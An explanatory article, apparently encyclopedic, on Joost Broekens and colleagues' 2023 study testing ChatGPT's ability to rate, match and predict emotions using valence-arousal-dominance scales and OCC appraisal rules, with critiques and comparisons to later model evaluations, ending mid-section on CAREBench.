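# Joost Broekens on the affective capabilities of large language models

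## The 2023 study and the ideas behind it

Affective computing is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems to detect, represent, simulate or influence human emotion. Large language models are trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word, and were not designed for this work. In early 2023, Joost Broekens, a computer scientist at Leiden University in the Netherlands, and five co-authors tested whether the best-known of these models, OpenAI's ChatGPT, could do some of it from written instructions alone.

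Broekens, Hilpert and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* that ChatGPT rated the feelings in short descriptions of situations much as people do. It did less well when it had to reason with its own ratings and use them to match situations to emotion words. Given written rules for when each emotion arises, it mostly predicted the right one. These findings are about ChatGPT as it was in February and March 2023, several generations behind today's models.

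Broekens heads Leiden University's research group on affective computing and human-robot interaction, according to the university's *Affective Computing and the interaction between humans and socially interactive agents* (2026). Broekens also co-founded two companies, Daisys and Interactive Robotics, the second of which uses social robots in teaching. Leiden University's staff profile, *Joost Broekens*, lists Broekens as president elect of the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC), the field's main international body, while Broekens's personal page, also titled *Joost Broekens* and last edited in October 2021, lists Broekens as president. Both are out of date, since AAAC's *Committees* lists Gary McKeown as president and does not include Broekens.

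Of the co-authors, Bernhard Hilpert, Suzan Verberne and Aske Plaat worked at Leiden, Kim Baraka at VU Amsterdam and Patrick Gebhard at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The paper appeared at the September 2023 conference on Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction (ACII), the AAAC's annual meeting, and won an honourable mention, according to VU Amsterdam's *Social AI Group Paper wins Honorable Mention Award at ACII 2023* (2023). MIT Media Lab's *Affective Computing + Intelligent Interaction (ACII) 2023* (2023) gives that year's theme as context and multimodality, and Broekens's earlier systems had needed the most human help with context.

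### Three scales for a feeling

The study describes a feeling with three numbers. Valence runs from negative to positive, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from powerless to in control. The usual abbreviation is VAD, though older work often uses PAD, with "pleasure" in place of valence.

Affective Norms for English Text (ANET), which Bradley and Lang published in 2007, contains 120 short descriptions of situations, with average human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance on scales from 1 to 9. One describes a speaker who stands in front of an audience, finds that all the notes and graphics are gone, and begins to shake and mumble. People rated it 1.90 for valence, 7.66 for arousal and 2.12 for dominance. Driving in the winning run of a close game got 8.37, 8.15 and 7.56, so people found it about as arousing, but pleasant and under control. Lying half asleep in bed on a Sunday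 morning got 7.41, 2.21 and 6.76.

In all three cases, dominance roughly follows valence. *In Defense of Dominance* (Broekens, 2012) argued that this third scale is still not redundant, and that anyone who models or measures affect should take it seriously. The article collected examples where dominance had proved useful, some in simulating emotion and some in measuring what users felt.

Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so valence alone cannot distinguish them, but dominance can. Someone whose plans are spoiled by another person, for example, may be angry at the culprit or sad about the loss. Van der Ham and Broekens (2011) noted that earlier models tie anger to high dominance and sadness to low dominance, and they used dominance to choose which of the two a virtual character should express.

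Broekens and colleagues cite one earlier attempt to predict ANET ratings automatically, which covered valence and arousal but not dominance. Their 2023 study added dominance. Broekens and Verberne have since applied the method in *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026), which used eight language models to rate text on all three scales.

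### Appraisal and the OCC model

VAD describes a feeling but does not explain where it came from, so the study used appraisal theory for that. An appraisal is a person's judgement of what an event means for their goals, and according to appraisal theories, this judgement produces the emotion. The theories are meant to explain why an event causes one emotion rather than another, and why quite different events can cause the same one.

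Appraisal theory is one of several theories of emotion. *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (2024) traces its empirical version to the psychologist Magda Arnold in 1960 and ranks it third among the major psychological theories. Basic emotion theory, which starts from a short list of distinct emotions, is the most influential, and its main rival is psychological constructivism, which treats emotions as assembled from more general mental ingredients. Most appraisal theorists once took appraisal to be necessary and sufficient for emotion, but by the time of Broekens's *Affect and Learning* (2007), the common view was the more modest one that it is an important component.

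For programmers, though, appraisal theory has an obvious attraction. If emotions follow from goals and events, then a program that keeps track of goals and events can work out emotions. The version they have used most is the OCC model, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988. It defines 22 emotions (later 24) by the conditions under which each arises, and it has three branches:

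- **Events**, which a person judges by their consequences for goals. A desirable event that has happened brings joy, and an undesirable one that might happen brings fear.
- **Actions**, which a person approves or disapproves of by reference to norms.
- **Objects**, which a person likes or dislikes.

In their introduction to the journal issue that carried Broekens's defence of dominance, Hudlicka and Gunes observed that most models for generating emotions in artificial agents used OCC. *Modeling Induced Pleasure through Cognitive Appraisal Prediction via Multimodal Fusion* (2026) still counts OCC among the most widely adopted frameworks and credits it with needing only eight appraisal variables.

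Ortony, Clore and Collins wanted to work backwards from emotional experiences to the thoughts that precede them, and did not offer their conditions as an exhaustive set of universal rules for how people appraise things. They also warned that a person's standards and tastes need not be internally consistent. Because of this warning, Broekens and colleagues used only the event branch, from which they wrote rules for twelve emotions.

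### What the older systems could not read

Broekens had been trying to turn appraisal theory into working programs for almost two decades. The first obstacle was the theory's vagueness. Broekens complained in a 2007 thesis that psychologists had described appraisal too loosely for anyone to program it, so designers filled the gaps with their own assumptions and nobody could tell whether a program implemented the theory correctly.

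The thesis therefore proposed a formal notation with three kinds of process. Perception processes select information from the outside world and turn it into mental objects. Appraisal processes give those objects values on dimensions such as valence or agency (who is responsible). Mediating processes turn the values into emotions of a certain intensity. Broekens used the notation to combine two existing appraisal theories and then to specify a computer model. He returned to the subject in *Formal Models of Appraisal*, a 2008 journal paper with Doug DeGroot and Walter Kosters.

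One example in the thesis is a robot that reacts with fear when someone suggests a trip to a rollercoaster park. An engineer might look for a bug, but a formal description of the theory behind the robot's emotions could show that the fear was legitimate, because it was raining and the robot had appraised the rain as a threat of rust. The example assumes that something has already noticed the rain and connected it with rust. The notation includes perception but doesn't specify how a machine should do it.

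GAMYGDALA, an emotion engine for computer games, avoids the difficulty by giving that job to the game's developer. Popescu, Broekens and van Someren (2013, in print 2014) compared it to a physics engine, in that the developer supplies a few properties and the software does the rest. The developer first lists what each character wants or dreads, with a utility from −1 to 1. The developer then annotates each relevant game event with its likelihood and its congruence, a number from −1 to 1 for how far the event helps or blocks an outcome.

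Their example is a knight who dreads the death of a princess (utility −1). News arrives that a monster has attacked her. The developer has given this event a likelihood of 0.5 and a congruence of 0.8 with her death. The engine then calculates:

- desirability of the event = congruence × utility = 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8
- likelihood of her death = (congruence × likelihood of the event + 1) / 2 = (0.8 × 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.7
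- intensity of the emotion = |desirability × change in likelihood| = |−0.8 × 0.7| = 0.56

In the last line, the first news counts as a rise from zero, as it does in the engine's printed traces. An undesirable outcome has become more likely but is not certain, so the knight feels fear under the OCC conditions. A monster that wants the princess dead would feel hope at the same news. The engine covered sixteen of the OCC emotions and could convert them into the three PAD scales. It took 0.816 seconds to appraise events for 5,000 characters with five goals and twenty annotated events each.

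The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on a person to understand the event and choose the value 0.8. The engine has no information about what a monster is or why an attack by one is bad for a princess. This is acceptable in a game, because the developer decides what can happen and can annotate it in advance. It is much harder to see how this could work for a robot in conversation, where a person may mention a failed exam, a sick parent or lost notes, and nobody has assigned values to these events beforehand.

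Broekens and colleagues describe the need for contextual understanding as a critical problem for computational models of appraisal, because the models' formal rules can't be applied to a situation without it. This is a symbol grounding problem, which means that the symbols in a formal model have to be connected to the situations they stand for. A rule such as "an undesirable event might happen" is useless until something recognises that feeling unprepared the night before an exam is an instance of it. A language model seemed a possible solution because its training text includes a great many descriptions of exams.

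### How the six experiments worked

At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on text, tuned on conversations and refined with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards preferred answers. The researchers used zero-shot prompting, which means they described a task without giving worked examples or training the model further. Few-shot prompting supplies roughly 3 to 50 examples, and fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled data. A good zero-shot result suggests that the model picked up the relevant ability from its general training, but it could also mean that the training text included the test material. The paper does not examine this possibility, although ANET had been in circulation since 2007.

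The researchers ran six experiments to answer three questions. How well can ChatGPT rate situations and emotion words for valence, arousal and dominance? Does it represent what the words and scales mean, so that it can match situations to words and generate new situations? Can it predict an emotion by following a given appraisal theory?

| Task for ChatGPT | Material | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
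| Rate situations on VAD | All 120 ANET situations | Average human ratings |
| Rate emotion words on VAD | 151 words from Russell and Mehrabian (1977) | Average human ratings |
| Match situations to words by their VAD numbers | 20 situations, 20 words | Distances between ChatGPT's own ratings |
| Match situations to words freely | The same 20 and 20 | One emotion expert's choices |
| Invent situations to fit a VAD description | Nine combinations of values | The same expert's classification |
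| Predict emotions from OCC-based rules | Twelve situations by the authors | The emotion each situation was meant to illustrate |

Each experiment began in a new chat session, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The matching tasks used the 20 situations and 20 words on which the original human raters had agreed most closely. This excluded ambiguous cases, which made the standard clearer and probably made the test easier.

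The standards vary in strength. The ANET and word ratings are averages over many people. The expert was independent of the team but was only one person, so the study can't show how often a second expert would have chosen differently. In the last experiment, Broekens and colleagues wrote both the rules and the situations, which leaves little room for the messiness of real events. The paper also reports no repeated runs, although ChatGPT can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers call the work exploratory, which seems accurate.

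They report two statistics for the two rating experiments. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no such relation) to 1 (a perfect match in pattern). The root-mean-square error measures the typical size of the gap between prediction and human rating, and is calculated by squaring each gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root. It is needed because constant errors don't affect the correlation. If ChatGPT had rated every situation 0.2 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation would still be 1, while the root-mean-square error would be 0.2.

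## Rating, matching and inventing emotional situations

ChatGPT did best when it only had to rate situations numerically. Broekens and colleagues asked it for ratings on the three scales, each from 0 to 1 and to two decimal places, then entered the 120 ANET situations in batches of 20. They then did the same with 151 emotion words. The table gives the correlations with average human ratings, with root-mean-square errors in brackets.

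| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 120 situations | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.82 (0.10) | 0.82 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned model, 120 situations | 0.92 | 0.86 | not attempted |
| ChatGPT, 151 words | 0.89 (0.12) | 0.66 (0.13) | 0.68 (0.13) |

### Rating situations

The fine-tuned model in the second row comes from Mendes and Martins (2023), *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers*. They started with XLM-RoBERTa-large, a language model pre-trained on about 100 languages, and trained it further on 34 collections of words and short texts with human ratings. They split each collection in half, trained on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped. When their model rated an ANET situation, it had therefore already been trained on human ratings of about 60 others. ChatGPT, which was given no examples, did slightly better on valence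 and slightly worse on arousal.

ANET is an easy test, though. Across all 34 collections, the same fine-tuned model's correlations were only 0.81 for valence and 0.70 for arousal. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017) describes ANET's sentences as designed for psychological research. Many are extreme, such as a truck skidding towards you or your father falling to the floor unable to breathe, so the human ratings vary widely from sentence to sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of valence is 0.33 in ANET and 0.09 in Buechel and Hahn's own collection, also called EmoBank, which is much larger and made up of ordinary sentences. ANET's wider spread makes a high correlation easier to get, because a model's ratings can each be off by a fair amount and still follow the overall pattern.

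The correlations also don't show that ChatGPT used less of the dominance scale than people did. None of its dominance scores exceeds 0.65 in the 20 situations for which the paper prints ratings. People gave a match-saving volleyball block 7.82 out of 9, which converts to 0.85, while ChatGPT gave it 0.59.

Amin, Mao and colleagues, in *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, argue that asking a chatbot for absolute scores is unfair because it has never learned how a particular set of raters used their scale. They instead asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which of two texts was more intense. The models did better at this than the simpler trained systems used as baselines.

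### The trouble with dominance

The dominance result depended on explaining the term in the prompt. In a pilot on the 20 situations that people had rated most consistently, the prompt named dominance without explaining it. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.98 for valence and 0.91 for arousal, but at −0.39 for dominance. Broekens and colleagues suspected confusion about whose experience ChatGPT was supposed to rate. They added a sentence, based on Broekens's 2012 article, defining dominance as the control experienced by the main person in the situation. The correlation for dominance rose to 0.93.

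Some of the pilot scores fit their explanation. ChatGPT gave 0.73 to a scene in which a street gang with knives surrounds you, where the gang is in control. With the new sentence, the score fell to 0.11. But the highest pilot score, 0.80, went to a panic attack, where nobody else is in control. Across the 20 situations, the pilot dominance scores correlate at 0.88 with ChatGPT's arousal scores, a figure calculated from the paper's table. ChatGPT seems to have treated "dominance" as something like intensity.

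This failure is also some evidence that ChatGPT had not memorised the ANET norms, since a model reproducing a published table should have got the dominance column right along with the other two. It doesn't rule out partial recall or show whether the situations themselves were in the training text.

The final test's 120 situations included the 20 from the pilot, so the researchers evaluated their prompt partly on situations they had used to revise it. Their single change came from an existing definition, so they probably did not tune the prompt to those particular situations. But they don't report separate results for the other 100, where the correlation for dominance is probably somewhat below 0.82.

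A bigger problem is that human ratings of valence and dominance correlate at 0.93 across the 20 printed situations, the same as the correlation between ChatGPT's dominance ratings and the human ones. ChatGPT's valence ratings correlate at 0.89 with human dominance. A system with no notion of control could therefore have reused its valence scores as dominance scores and done almost as well.

ChatGPT sometimes distinguished valence from dominance. It rated laughing with friends until the tears come 0.88 for valence but only 0.51 for dominance, and people made a similar distinction (8.56 and 5.8 out of 9). People also found a cockroach on a pizza about as unpleasant as losing their notes before a presentation, but felt more in control of it (3.95 against 2.12). ChatGPT gave the two situations nearly the same dominance ratings, 0.06 and 0.03. A good test of dominance would need many situations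 that are unpleasant but under control, and the 20 printed ones include none that people clearly rated that way.

### Rating single words

ChatGPT's ratings of emotion words matched people's less well than its ratings of situations did, especially for arousal and dominance. Broekens and colleagues attribute this to context, since a described situation contains more information about feelings than a word. That is surely part of the reason, but the prompt also referred to the control of "the main person in the situation", and a single word has no situation or main person.

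Two of the largest disagreements suggest that ChatGPT and the human raters understood the task differently. The human ratings are centred on zero, while ChatGPT's run from 0 to 1. People rated "controlling" as fairly pleasant (0.47), while ChatGPT rated it as clearly unpleasant (0.16). Perhaps the raters imagined feeling in charge, and ChatGPT rated what it is like to deal with a controlling person. For "loved", people gave a dominance of −0.18, slightly towards powerless, and ChatGPT gave 0.82. The human answer makes sense because being loved depends on someone else, but it isn't obvious from the word alone.

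Individual words like these matter a lot in small samples. Among the 20 words that people had rated most consistently, ChatGPT's correlation for dominance was 0.74, but it would have been 0.88 without "loved".

### Matching by numbers

The third experiment asked whether ChatGPT could use its own ratings. In one session it rated the same 20 situations and 20 words. The researchers then told it to match each situation to a word "based on their closeness of values". They checked the answers with the ordinary formula for distance in three dimensions:

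distance = √((V₁ − V₂)² + (A₁ − A₂)² + (D₁ − D₂)²)

ChatGPT matched the ruined presentation with the word "enjoyment", although its own ratings put the two far apart. In the rating experiments, it gave the presentation 0.06, 0.86 and 0.03, and "enjoyment" 0.91, 0.79 and 0.67. The distance between them is √(0.85² + 0.07² + 0.64²), or about 1.07. "Confused" (0.24, 0.43 and 0.30) is only 0.54 from the presentation. ChatGPT produced fresh ratings in the matching session, and by those "enjoyment" was the 18th closest of the 20 words.

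ChatGPT chose the closest word for only 3 of the 20 situations. The median rank of its choices was 4, and 15 of them were among the five closest words, compared with about 5 expected by chance. So its choices were related to the numbers, but ChatGPT was not carrying out the instruction.

Broekens and colleagues conclude that the model matched by meaning instead, and went wrong when the list had no suitable word, as was the case for fear. This explains some of the choices. "Triumphant" suits driving in the winning run, and "aggressive" describes the street gang, though not the person it surrounds.

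This explanation does not account for "enjoyment" for a ruined presentation or "excited" for a cockroach on a pizza, which are also bad matches in meaning. The next experiment makes the explanation look even weaker. When ChatGPT could match the same lists freely, it chose "confused" and "mildly annoyed" for the presentation, so it was capable of a sensible answer. Only 5 of its 20 choices in the numerical task matched either of the two words it freely chose for the same situation.

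A simpler explanation is that the task required too much arithmetic. Doing it properly meant comparing 400 distances, and the prompt did not ask ChatGPT to show its steps. ChatGPT may have used some of the numbers and ignored others. "Enjoyment" and "excited" are both close to their situations in arousal but far from them in valence, though two examples are weak evidence.

### Matching freely

In the fourth experiment, ChatGPT was given one situation at a time with the 20 words and picked the two that fitted best. The emotion expert did the same. Both of ChatGPT's words matched the expert's in 2 situations, and one word matched in 11.

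A random pair of words from the 20 would overlap with the expert's pair in about 4 of the 20 situations, because 37 of the 190 possible pairs (19.5%) contain at least one of the expert's two choices. ChatGPT's 13 is far better than chance.

But random choice is a weak baseline, because the expert used some words repeatedly. Someone who answered "alert" and "mildly annoyed" every time would have overlapped with the expert in 9 situations. That strategy is only available in hindsight, but it shows how much a short list with a few all-purpose words can inflate the result.

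Broekens and colleagues found that most mismatches came from a difference in perspective. The expert had rated what the person felt, while ChatGPT had partly rated the situation as a whole, so it called many bad situations "serious". When a new prompt asked explicitly for the feeling of the person involved, full matches rose to 3 and partial matches stayed at 11.

The new prompt also made ChatGPT break the rules more often. It was told to use only words from the list, but it offered "anxious" for the presentation, "disgusted" for the cockroach and "panicked" for the panic attack. These counted against it, although they are better answers than anything on the list. The expert kept to the list and had to describe the panic attack as "alert" and "aggressive", so the comparison in cases like this is between makeshift answers.

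### Inventing situations

The fifth experiment reversed the first. ChatGPT received eight combinations of high and low values, plus a neutral one, and for each had to invent a situation of about 50 words in which a man would feel that way. The same expert classified all nine stories as intended.

One of the harder combinations was low valence, low arousal and high dominance, meaning unpleasant, calm and in control. ChatGPT wrote about a man who expects praise at a performance review but gets harsh criticism. He stays calm, takes control of the conversation and presents a plan to improve. This is a good answer and shows that ChatGPT could separate dominance from valence when the prompt required it.

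The stories are easy to classify, however, partly because they often repeat the prompt in other words. The man at the review "remains calm and composed" and is "taking control of the conversation". Another man "felt powerless" in the rain. An expert could sort these stories by their adjectives without considering the events.

The stories are less convincing when they rely more on events to convey the feelings. In the story for high valence, arousal and dominance, a man cheers as his wife finishes a marathon in her best time, and it's unclear what he controls. In the story for high valence and arousal but low dominance, ChatGPT conveyed the lack of control by having a man feel "like a spectator" at his own surprise party. The man at the marathon is literally a spectator, yet the expert classified him as in control.

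Broekens and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT succeeded here, though it failed at numerical matching, because this task required only one step, from values to a story, and the values were just "high" or "low". Their explanation seems right, but the experiment used only one story per combination, and the paper doesn't say whether the expert knew which combinations to expect.

### What later models do

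Later models still rate valence more accurately than arousal. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, tested GPT-4o on ANEW, an older collection of rated words by the makers of ANET. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. The arousal figure is higher than ChatGPT's 0.66 in 2023, which suggests progress but doesn't prove it, because the two models were tested on different lists. A likely reason for the gap between valence and arousal is that arousal, according to *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), depends on context that a single word lacks.

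Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate over 100,000 words. The models largely agreed with one another on valence, but model-specific differences accounted for 22.6% of the variation in arousal ratings, against 4.8% for valence. The models' ratings also matched human ratings better when the researchers averaged several answers instead of taking a single fixed answer, so a study with one run per item, like the 2023 one, may slightly understate what a model can do.

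Dominance is still difficult. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that models matched human word ratings less well on dominance than on valence or arousal. On whole sentences the results are worse. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested four models on 2,000 sentences from EmoBank:

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
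|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

These results show that the correlations of 0.82 and above on ANET cannot be assumed for everyday text, but not that models have got worse since 2023. The models here are small or cheap, and EmoBank's ordinary sentences differ much less in feeling than ANET's emergencies and victories. The prompt also described dominance only as "submissive to dominant" and asked for the reader's feelings. In 2023, ChatGPT failed at rating dominance until the researchers explained it, so a better explanation might have helped here too.

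*REGARD* (2026) also raises the question of whose control to rate. People and two language models scored texts, including one about the 1992 elections in Tajikistan. The models gave that text an average dominance of 0.10, while people gave it 0.80. According to the paper, the models responded to the crisis and people to the power. The paper presents this as an example of a large disagreement, so it isn't typical, but both readings are reasonable.

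Choosing a label is often harder for models than rating intensity. *Emotionally Aligned*, by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, used 11 short stories and human ratings from an earlier study that Broekens co-wrote. It measured R², the share of the variation in human answers that a model's answers account for. On four stories about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it rated the intensity of each emotion and 0.00 when it had to pick one. However, the smaller Phi-4 did better at picking than at rating, and four stories are a very small sample.

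With more labels and ordinary sentences, even strong models disagree with the answer key most of the time. *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 sentences with 13 possible labels. The models got between 38% and 40% right, compared with about 8% for random guessing. The researchers interpret the near-identical scores as a limit that models share when given no examples. But unreliable labels would produce the same pattern, and people often disagree about emotions in short texts. In the other dataset that Inoshita and colleagues used, all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments.

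Their results also suggest which emotions models recognise. Agreement with people was highest for gratitude, with a correlation that reached 0.76, and very low for realisation, where it never exceeded 0.18. Grateful people tend to say "thank you", while someone who has just realised something may not use any particular word. ANET situations seldom name the feeling either, but an event such as a truck skidding makes it fairly clear.

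Fine-tuned models have kept their advantage on this broader material. In *EmoLLMs*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained open models on 234,000 examples, and these models beat ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven of eight tasks that required a numerical score. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) found that models without such training predicted arousal poorly, and that a fine-tuned model with only 7 billion parameters outperformed all of them. ChatGPT's near tie with a fine-tuned model in 2023 was real, but it depended a good deal on testing with ANET.

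## Predicting emotions from written rules

In the sixth experiment, Broekens and colleagues put a theory of emotion into the prompt and asked ChatGPT to apply it. They wanted to know whether the model could follow a precise logical structure, or was "programmable" in their words. In the rating and matching tasks, ChatGPT could rely on what it had learned about feelings in training. Here the prompt told it to use twelve rules and nothing else.

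### The rules and the exam

The researchers called their set of rules chatOCC. It covers only the event branch of the OCC model, so it can't predict anger, gratitude or remorse, which each combine an event with an action. In OCC, anger combines distress about an event with disapproval of whoever caused it, as Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer explain in *A formal model of emotion triggers* (2011).

The prompt named four appraisals without defining them, but the rules make their meaning fairly clear:

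- **Desirability:** whether the event is good or bad for someone's goal.
- **Certainty:** whether it has happened or only might happen.
- **Confirmation:** whether something the person expected came about.
- **Liking of another person:** whether the event happened to a friend or an enemy.

The rules came next, written from the perspective of a student called Anne. ChatGPT had to name her most likely emotion, briefly explain how the rule matched the story, and rate the emotion's intensity as low, medium or high.

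| Emotion | Rule | Story | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Something desirable for Anne just happened | Anne passes her exam | Joy |
| Distress | Something undesirable for Anne just happened | Anne fails | Distress |
| Happy for | Something desirable for a friend just happened | Bruno passes; they get along | Happy for |
| Pity | Something undesirable for a friend just happened | Bruno fails; they get along | Pity |
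| Gloating | Something undesirable for an enemy just happened | Bruno fails; they don't get along | Gloating |
| Resentment | Something desirable for an enemy just happened | Bruno passes; they don't get along | Resentment |
| Hope | Something desirable for Anne might happen | Anne feels ready for tomorrow's exam | Hope |
| Fear | Something undesirable for Anne might happen | Anne doesn't feel ready for it | Fear |
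| Satisfaction | Something desirable that Anne expected happened | Anne was sure of success and passes | Satisfaction |
| Despair | Something undesirable that Anne expected happened | Anne was sure of disaster and fails | **Distress** |
| Relief | Something undesirable that Anne expected did not happen | Anne was sure of disaster and passes | Relief |
| Disappointment | Something desirable that Anne expected did not happen | Anne was sure of success and fails | **Distress** |

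Small changes to the story change the emotion. If Anne passes, she feels joy. If she passes after being sure she had failed, she feels relief. If she dislikes Bruno, she feels resentment when he passes and gloats when he fails. If the exam is tomorrow, she can only hope or fear.

The prompt did not specify that passing an exam is desirable, or that people who get along count as friends. In the GAMYGDALA engine, a developer would have to enter such judgements by hand. OCC describes events as simply people's construals of what happens, and Steunebrink and colleagues remark that construing events is "far from simple" for a computer. ChatGPT managed it in all twelve stories, since it treated failing as bad for Anne even in its two wrong answers.

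### Why distress?

ChatGPT gave the intended emotion in 10 of 12 stories and answered "distress" for both despair and disappointment. Broekens and colleagues suggest that it may not have accounted for what Anne had expected. But it correctly identified satisfaction and relief, which also depend on her expectations. They say it remains unclear why it answered "distress".

Part of the explanation is that the rules overlap. When Anne fails an exam, whether she was sure of passing or sure of failing, something undesirable for her has just happened, so the distress rule applies. As quoted in the paper, the prompt includes no instruction to prefer the more specific rule. According to Steunebrink and colleagues, disappointment and confirmed fears are types of distress in OCC itself, and two of the model's three authors confirmed their diagram of this structure. So "distress" was less specific than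 the intended answer but didn't contradict it.

Only four of the stories fit two rules in this way. ChatGPT was right in two of these and in all eight of the others. The overlap does not explain why both mistakes were about bad news, because the joy rule is just as true when Anne is relieved or satisfied. The pattern may be chance. If ChatGPT had picked at random between the two matching rules each time, it would have got both stories about one kind of news right and both about the other wrong one time in eight, and the paper reports only one run per story.

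The labels may also have mattered. "Despair" is a strong word for failing an exam you expected to fail, and "distress" arguably fits better. The label can't explain the other mistake, since "disappointment" is what most people would call their reaction to failing an exam they were sure of passing. ChatGPT would probably have got this one right without any rules, so the error is weak evidence that it was using them. Telling it to prefer the most specific rule might have fixed both answers, as an extra sentence fixed the dominance ratings, but the paper reports no such attempt.

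### Following a theory or having one

The score of 10 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the stories, and wrote only one story per emotion. The stories differ in only a few phrases, such as "passed", "failed", "do not get along" and "disaster", so a short program that searched for these phrases could have scored 12 out of 12.

The study also didn't test ChatGPT without the rules for comparison. In nearly all the stories, the rules and common sense give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one ChatGPT used. A better test of whether it is programmable would change the rules to conflict with common sense, for example by stating that Anne feels pity when an enemy succeeds. If ChatGPT then answered "pity", it would be following the rules.

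Even that would only show that ChatGPT can follow a theory it is given, not that it appraises situations in a human-like way without one. The experiment also prompted ChatGPT for intensity, but the paper reports no intensity results.

*Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* (Tak and Gratch, 2023), from the same conference, addressed both gaps. Tak and Gratch gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions from psychological experiments, without any appraisal rules. They began with people's written memories, such as the death of a grandfather. The models rated each memory on seven appraisals, including how much the event mattered and who was responsible, and listed up to four emotions.

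The models' appraisals and emotion labels matched people's fairly well. In 80% of 35 stories, at least one of GPT-3.5's labels was identical to one of the narrator's, and the figure for GPT-4 was 77%. This measure is generous because the models always gave four labels. GPT-3.5's first label matched in only 43% of stories, and GPT-4's in 37%. The links between appraisals and emotions were less humanlike. How positive people felt depended mainly on whether the situation was what they wanted, as appraisal theory predicts, whereas for GPT-3.5 it depended mainly on whether things were expected to turn out as wished.

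Tak and Gratch tested predictions of intensity with a coin-flipping game in which the first player to get four heads wins. They varied the state of the game from lost to won, and the stakes from "a little bit" of money to "a lot", and collected 1,500 answers from each model. Both models were poor at predicting how strongly people felt and how people's attachment to winning changed during the game. They misjudged the chance of winning even when the game was already over. GPT-4 improved when it was told that the game had ended and that it should avoid noncommittal answers such as 50. When the stakes were exact sums from $1 to $1 million, the answers looked almost random. So the intensity ratings may well have been chatOCC's least reliable output.

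### The average observer

Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, tested whether GPT-4's judgments about a person's feelings are closer to that person's own account or to what others would guess. They used 1,200 descriptions of real events. For each one, the writer and five readers had rated 21 appraisals, such as how sudden the event was. GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the writer on 20 of the 21. For suddenness, its agreement was 0.77 with the average reader and 0.55 with the writer, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

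The average reader was only slightly better than GPT-4 at guessing the author's ratings, so this defect is not unique to the model. A model said to match human judgement may therefore match the average reader without matching the author. The average reader's view may be what is needed for writing a story, but Tak and Gratch point out that in a therapy application the model should be close to what the particular person feels.

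They also tested GPT-4 on 200 short stories that earlier researchers had written to evoke 20 emotions. Its appraisals correlated with people's at 0.76 or above on nine of ten dimensions. The exception, at 0.53, was whether the emotion concerned something that had already happened, and people also disagreed with each other about this. OCC uses this distinction to separate hope from joy and fear from distress. ChatGPT made the distinction correctly in the exam stories, but those stated explicitly whether the exam was tomorrow or over.

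The most striking result was that GPT-4's ratings separated emotions more neatly than people's did. Tak and Gratch trained a classifier to identify each story's intended emotion from the ten appraisal ratings alone. It was right 45.8% of the time with people's ratings and 94.5% of the time with GPT-4's. This doesn't mean GPT-4 is twice as perceptive, because it was in effect a single rater answering each question eight times with little variation, while the human ratings came from many people. GPT-4's ratings also followed the textbook pattern for each emotion more closely than people's did.

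Newer models do the same. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) compared 72 people with eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 270 everyday scenarios. The task for both was to imagine being in the scenario and feeling a named emotion, then rate 17 appraisals. The models' ratings varied less within each emotion than people's did, and differed more between emotions. Ratings from different companies' models were also more alike than ratings from different groups of people. Giving the models demographic personas didn't make the structure of their ratings more human.

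This makes tests like the exam stories look even easier, because rules that assign one emotion to each kind of event suit a system with sharp emotional categories. People's feelings about failing an exam vary much more than such rules allow.

### CAREBench

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, ran a much harder test with real events. They asked people to describe a recent emotional experience, with a chatbot's help in assembling the text, and collected 1,000 accounts. Each narrator then did three things:

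1. Explained in their own words how much the event mattered, whether they had expected it, how it helped or hurt, whether they felt in control, and who was responsible.
2. Rated 22 statements about these appraisals, such as "This is a good situation".
3. Rated how positive and how negative they felt, and chose any number of emotion labels.

Five outside observers did the same for each of 500 accounts, trying to answer as the narrator would. Six models did the same task: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two smaller general models (Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3.5-9B), and two models with specialised training (PsyLLM and EmoLLaMA). The observers' and models' answers were scored against the narrator's own. F1 in the table is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing labels.

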